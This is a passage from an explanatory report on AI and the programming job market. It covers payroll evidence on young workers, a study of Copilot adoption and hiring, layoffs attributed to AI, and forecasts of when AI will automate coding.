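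Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths rose about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

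Firms reduced young workers' employment by hiring fewer of them. People left or lost their jobs less often, and base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help them with a task, young workers' employment followed no clear pattern.

The 19% covers bank tellers and bookkeepers as well as programmers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the fall in employment at 20% for young software developers alone.

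ADP's customers are not typical of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only about two in the government's large American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, though, the gap was 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. Those sectors include most software firms, so the ADP evidence is more reliable for programmers than for office workers in general.

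In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who both work at Anthropic, measured jobs' exposure to AI by what people use it for, not only by what it could do. A job scores higher on their "observed exposure" if AI could in theory do its tasks, people often use Claude for those tasks at work, and Claude does them with little human involvement. Programmers and developers are among the most exposed workers on this measure too.

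Massenkoff and McCrory found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they did find that young people's rate of starting jobs in those occupations had fallen by 14% relative to other jobs. That result was barely statistically significant, and they noted that it might reflect people staying in their old jobs or errors in the survey. It fits the payroll data but would not be convincing on its own.

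### Copilot at 5,414 firms

Comparing occupations can't rule out that something other than AI affected office jobs after 2022. Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research compared firms instead in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). They studied 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of American programmers and already used GitHub to store and manage their code. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, went on sale to large companies in January 2023. Microsoft owns GitHub, so Dillon's employer has a commercial interest in the subject.

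Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't is misleading, because the buyers were larger and had hired more in the 2021 boom. Raymond and Dillon showed that such a comparison makes AI appear to cut technical hiring by about 10% but raise technical employment by almost 7%.

They needed a reason for buying Copilot that had nothing to do with a firm's hiring plans, and found one in the calendar. Large firms review their GitHub contracts on scheduled dates. Buying a new product is much easier at a review, because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. The firms had agreed these dates before Copilot went on sale, so Raymond and Dillon could compare firms that had reached their first review with firms still waiting for theirs:

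1. A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot.
2. Its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than that of firms still waiting.
3. Only about a fifth of firms had bought Copilot because of the review. If Copilot caused the whole difference in hiring, its effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate a 29% fall in quarterly hiring, or from about 55 people to 39 at a typical firm in the sample.

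The 7.6% figure is fairly reliable, but the 29% figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable fall in the number of technical staff, but the fall in hiring would have reduced it only slightly. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with about 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of its technical staff. They estimated that the number of technical staff fell by 1.6%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Departures did not noticeably increase either, although the data can't rule out a rise of up to 12%.

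Most of the drop in hiring was among beginners. Firms that bought Copilot hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, while Raymond and Dillon detected no change for experienced software engineers or for infrastructure engineers, who write less code. Firms also became choosier about the experienced software engineers they hired, who had graduated about 1.3 years earlier on average and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree.

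Raymond and Dillon think that junior coding jobs consist mostly of separate tasks that someone else specifies and checks, while senior jobs combine coding with design and responsibility. This fits Garicano's argument that employers can automate a job more easily when its tasks are easy to separate. It may also explain why AI could help novices most in experiments and still lead firms to want fewer of them.

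The hiring data end in June 2025. Copilot in those years mainly suggested code and answered questions, so the study provides little evidence about how firms are responding to today's agents.

### Was it AI?

AI can't have started the slump. Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists three possible causes: the Federal Reserve's sharp interest rate rises, which began that month, pandemic over-hiring, and remote work. Laura Ullrich, director of economic research at Indeed Hiring Lab, also blames overstaffing for part of the weakness, according to CIO Dive.

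Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations against the roughly 18-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Rival explanation | Their test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap at 18 points | The sensitivity figures come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods |
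| Pandemic over-hiring | Exposed occupations had lost their pandemic gains by November 2022, then fell about 17 points further | Some exposed jobs may have been declining for other reasons before ChatGPT |
| A tax rule that from 2022 stopped American firms deducting software development costs at once | Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations gave similar results | The rule may still have cut hiring of programmers |
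| Remote work, which may make beginners harder to train | Allowing for it reduced the gap to 15 points | Other researchers, using online profiles and job adverts, found that it explains much more |
| Worse schooling during the pandemic | Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points | AI may be best at what graduates learn, so this test may remove some of AI's own effect |

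The tax rule is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss for programmers. Leaving programmers out of the sample shows that young people in other exposed jobs also lost ground, but not why young programmers did. Crane and Soto's method can't separate the tax rule's effect from AI's either, because a rule about software costs would affect programmers in every industry, just as AI would.

The Copilot study better accounts for the tax rule and interest rates. Both were the same in any given month for American firms with different review dates, so they should not explain why hiring fell first at firms with earlier reviews. Raymond and Dillon also checked whether annual budget cuts that coincide with reviews could explain the fall. They found that reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, and no effect on the hiring of accountants afterward.

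Average technical hiring at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study fell 29% between 2022 and 2024, which happens to match their estimate for firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. They attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot. The higher figure assumes that every firm that bought Copilot reacted as strongly as those that bought it because of a review. So AI probably made a bad period for beginners worse, and other factors caused at least about half of the fall in hiring up to 2024.

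Those other factors have since weakened, yet the gap for young workers has kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this a reason to suspect AI, because interest rates stopped rising and then fell while the gap widened. But they call their findings descriptive, and the evidence doesn't justify blaming AI for the whole 19%.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Company announcements give a more dramatic picture than the payroll data. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor examine three cases from 2026 and conclude that none is what it seemed:

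- Block, the payments company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller teams possible. But the company had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist there reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
- Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI, which he said wrote 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap has lost money every year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division, covering a range of roles, whereas AI would be expected to threaten programmers throughout the company.
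- Intuit, which sells accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

Executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. In one survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive that explanation better than financial problems.

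Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting mass layoffs has had a box for employers to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off across all the filings. These filings probably understate AI's role, because a company gains nothing by ticking the box and can usually point to another reason. Still, if AI had replaced thousands of workers in the state, some employers would probably have ticked it.

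A survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, published by *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026, helps explain the difference. In anticipation of what AI would do, 21% of them had made large job cuts and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Most of the job losses that companies attribute to AI are therefore based on what they expect it to do.

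Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. Many executives cut staff before they had any AI able to replace them, so some of them would not wait long for proof once human-level AI arrived. Slow committees and cautious managers are still a reason to expect years of delay, and cutting early can mean having to rehire.

### If firms only stopped hiring

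AI has reached several impressive levels of ability without causing mass layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause them once it reaches some level of ability, but the evidence can't rule out a level that AI hasn't reached yet.

Their own explanation for the lack of layoffs shows why. They say that dismissing staff destroys unwritten knowledge that a firm needs to use AI well, and that it also costs severance pay and damages morale. But a human-level AI could learn what the staff know before they leave, and the firm would then have much less reason to keep them.

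Each month, the average firm in the Copilot study hired technical workers equal to about 2.2% of its technical staff. If people leave at the same rate, and the hospital group with 20 programmers stopped hiring but sacked nobody, it would have about 15 programmers after one year, nine after three years and five after five years. In practice the decline would be slower, because people hold on to their jobs when nobody else is hiring.

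Full automation within months would therefore require firms to lay off nearly all their programmers, and nothing close to that appears in the data so far. If firms responded as they have to Copilot, by not replacing programmers who leave, full automation would take many years even with an AI that could do all of the work.

A long hiring freeze would also reduce the future number of experienced programmers, because fewer beginners would gain experience. If human-level AI took another 15 years to arrive, firms might run short of the senior engineers they now prefer to hire and have to start training beginners again.

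The data also lag behind the tools, because the payroll figures stop in June 2026 and most of the growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents came after May. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll figures every month, so it should show any change fairly soon. If firms began trusting AI with the whole job, they would probably stop hiring experienced engineers before dismissing the ones they had. Adverts for senior developers were still increasing in the year to May 2026.

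## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Payroll records show how employers have reacted to AI that does part of a programmer's job, but there are only forecasts of when AI will do all of it. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because forecasters are answering different questions.

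### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed forecasts of automated coding. Its model simulates a leading AI company's progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with software improvements that get more out of each chip. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates when the company will have that much, allowing for the help that AI gives the company's researchers. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the forecasters run the model many times with different values and report the range of dates.

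Estimating the requirement is the hardest part. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combine three ways of doing it.

The oldest method uses METR's time horizons. Forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have, then extend the trend until it reaches that horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, used to require a horizon of three years at 80% success. In April 2026 he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

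The date also depends on whether doublings get easier. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters expect the trend to bend upwards eventually. Suppose that the 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, that the next doubling takes four months, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, a little over nine doublings away:

| Time each doubling takes | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
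|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | May 2028 |
| The same as the one before | mid-2029 |
| 10% more than the one before | early 2031 |

These cases are hard to tell apart using three years of benchmark scores. In the full model, the effect can be far larger. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that this one setting could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

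Partly for this reason, the forecasters now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. After subtracting 1, that is growth from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

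The method is simple, but nobody has measured its inputs well. METR's trial with open-source developers implied an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an April survey. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. If the doubling time was three and a half months, as the Anthropic surveys imply after a correction for one unusually strong model, the calculation gives November 2027.

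The third method extrapolates revenue. The AI Futures Project described its simplest form in December 2025. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Fast-growing industries have always levelled off long before reaching that size, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

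In August, all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and the forecasters found this mildly encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the requirement, so a mistake anywhere else in the model would affect all three.

### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot, in both directions. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The group's December 2025 model moved it to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had not properly allowed for improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug. The other three years came from new estimates of inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need.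 Lifland had distrusted the first model enough to put his own median at 2030.

Since then the group's forecasts for the Automated Coder have moved earlier:

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 revision | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project attributed the April change mainly to METR's newer measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. The ranges remained very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

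The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of an AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

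They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028. They also reran the old model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, though it moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

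Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly looked for faults in the model, but there are good reasons to doubt the measurement too. METR's range was wide, and the 80% share of the acceleration attributed to AI was a guess. If AI caused only half of it, METR's central figure of 1.9 would imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.45. The runs that pass the filter are also unusual, so their dates would be misleading if the 1.7 turned out to be too high.

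Other forecasters reacted less strongly. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% but, if nobody slows down, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

### A simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa built one with eight, to see whether the conclusions survived. It ignores time horizons and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Instead it tracks f, the share of AI research that AI can do, with the formula

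f = 1 / (1 + (E/x)ᵛ)

where x is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half of the work, and v determines how quickly automation follows from better AI. People do whatever is left, so when f is 90% their labour goes ten times as far.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year. If that growth stayed constant and each uncertain input were in the middle of his range, the share of the work AI could do would reach 90% in early 2029, 99% in autumn 2031 and 99.9% in spring 2034. In his simulations, which also let automation speed up research and growth in computing power slow after 2029, the share reaches 99% in 2032.

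In this model, each tenfold cut in the work left for people takes about as long as the one before, and AI never does everything. Kwa chose that assumption to be conservative. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for coding passes 100% because the forecasters let it level off at 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. In both models, whether an AI company ever stops needing people to code depends on the modellers' assumptions, so the models can't provide evidence on that question.

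They do agree that AI research will change enormously. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

### What happens when the question changes

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116.

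Both questions included an instruction to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the first question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The gap also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away.

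The forecasts for when machines will outperform people also depended on how the survey asked the question. It asked half of its respondents for the chance that this would happen by a given year, such as 20 years after the survey. It asked the other half for the year by which the chance would be 10%, 50% or 90%. Respondents who named years put the 50% chance 17 years away, and those who gave chances put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. Their published date of 2047 would have been about a decade earlier if they had asked only for years, and about a decade later if they had asked only for chances.

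The researchers also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category, with 91 answers, was "computer and mathematical" work, which includes software developers, computer scientists and mathematicians. This contradicts the usual argument that programming will be automated early. People may see the difficulties of their own profession most clearly, or they may overestimate them.

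A newer panel gives similar dates for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its spring 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about an AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, put the median date at 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

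The question was about when most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, which could be some time after it first existed. Questions of this type are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel because of an error involving one of them, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

It isn't clear whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict the course of AI, among other things. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

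### How well AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* made specific predictions that people can check. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. But FutureSearch, a company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long, according to its *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025).

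Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and to between 70% and 90% in August. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing people during 2027. That would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or between summer 2027 and around the end of 2028 at 75%.

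Individual results varied widely around this average. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. METR's time horizons kept up with the intended trajectory, but advanced at only 66% of the pace of the published one, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research was also smaller than predicted, mostly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much it had been helping at the start.

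Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and most of the items they could measure were benchmarks, spending or revenue. The scenario looks worse on real tasks. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of the tasks that AI can complete inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100.

A separate contest suggests that people can forecast benchmarks fairly well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what had happened by the end of the year:

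| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

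Half of these forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, and their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as the other half's. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can disagree by decades about what the scores mean for jobs, so being right about 2025 is weak evidence that someone is right about 2030.

### Amodei's record

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He added that a programmer would still have to specify what the software was for and make the main design decisions.

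The deadline passed in September 2025 without the forecast coming true. In October, Ryan Greenblatt judged in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that AI was writing 90% of the code on some Anthropic teams, but only about half of the code merged across the company. He criticised Amodei for calling the prediction "absolutely true" anyway. The forecast was much further off for the industry as a whole. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, the chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI had written 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

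Greenblatt guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true nine to 15 months after Amodei made it. He was probably right, since Boris Cherny gave a figure of nearly 100% for Anthropic ten months after the forecast (Fortune, 2026). A blogger who had noted the prediction to mock it a year later concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei's main mistake was putting it too simply. So the forecast was a few months too early for Anthropic and still looks far too early for everyone else.

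According to Sengupta in *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction*, Amodei's six-to-12-month prediction at Davos in January 2026 was bolder because it covered "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. Windows Central's *Engineers don't write code anymore* (2026) also reports his caveats that making chips and training models would still take time and that it was "easy to see how this could take a few years". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and was on the same panel, thought AI might need to reach human level before it could improve itself without people in some fields.

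The 12 months in Amodei's forecast end in January 2027. With about six weeks left, OpenAI's agents still need help with most tasks of four to eight hours, so "all" would require a sudden improvement. "Most" is harder to rule out, because by Anthropic's count Claude succeeded on most of the company's hardest coding tasks in May. Amodei's caveats keep his forecast from being flatly wrong, but they also make it less useful to anyone planning a career.

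Anthropic has also made an official forecast, which is easier to test. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research proposes to count the forecast as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work and most remote white-collar jobs. In late 2025 Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, by June 2026 AI would have been completing most engineering tasks that take an AI company's employees two weeks. OpenAI's figures for October are far below that level.

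Predictions about other professions have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later there are more radiologists. Hinton treated one task, reading scans, as the whole job. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that more than a million of its cars would be working as driverless taxis the following year. That prediction failed because the technology wasn't capable enough. A car that can handle nearly every situation on the road still needs a driver for the rest.

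### When forecasters were too slow

Forecasters have also underestimated progress by just as much, mostly on tasks that a computer can check. In December 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so both the forecast and the result meant solving five problems.

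Forecasters also underestimated time horizons. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for the Mythos Preview. The median expert expected models to take until 2030 to reach eight hours, while METR's recent trend implies that they did so around October 2026. Greenblatt, whose scepticism about Anthropic's forecast has held up, had expected the trend to reach 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026, but it got there in April.

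Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has been wrong in both directions within one year. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50% horizon in December would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and she expected more than 100 by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's newest measurements, on a revised set of tasks, put the best models at about a working week, which is at the top of her January range and less than half of her March guess.

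The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one by 2040. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve one in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. McLau's forecast was about a year too early, and the surveyed researchers' estimate was more than two decades too late.

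This record is a reason to take short timelines seriously for programming that tests can check. It gives less support to short timelines for the rest of a programmer's job, where the optimists have made most of the mistakes. The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which measures what customers will pay for and has grown faster than even the optimists expected.

### Which date does each forecast concern?

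The forecasts look less contradictory when we separate the three dates of automation: when AI can do a programmer's job, when AI companies stop needing programmers, and when everyone else stops needing them.

| Forecast | Event | Nearest of the three dates | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of what engineers do | AI can do the job | by January 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | AI can do the job | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
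| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that human-level AI exists | AI can do the job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task, including physical ones | AI can do the job | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | AI can do the job | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Some way before AI companies stop needing programmers | November 2027 to January 2030 |
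| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Close to AI companies no longer needing programmers | 2027 |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company | AI companies stop needing programmers | start of 2032 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | Close to AI companies no longer needing programmers | 2032 |

The forecasts about AI companies are the easiest to compare, and they differ by about five years. Some of that gap may reflect new information, because Greenblatt's and Kwa's forecasts are older than METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasts of when AI will be able to do the job are much harder to compare, because Grace and colleagues include physical work such as wiring a house. Their dates are therefore too late for programming alone, by an unknown amount.

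It is safer to compare each group's answers to the same question over time. Grace and colleagues' forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year over the previous six years. Kokotajlo's forecast date for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier during 2026.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts how quickly AI will advance after the Automated Coder. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from that stage to far surpassing people at virtually every cognitive task in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three years. A forecaster can therefore expect the Automated Coder soon and still expect AI to need years more before it can do every other job.

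None of the forecasts in the table gives a date when hospitals and banks will stop needing programmers. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast of hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. The median expert expected these companies to still be hiring beginners at the end of 2040, with people who have no more than a year's experience making up 7.8% of new hires, up slightly from about 7% now.
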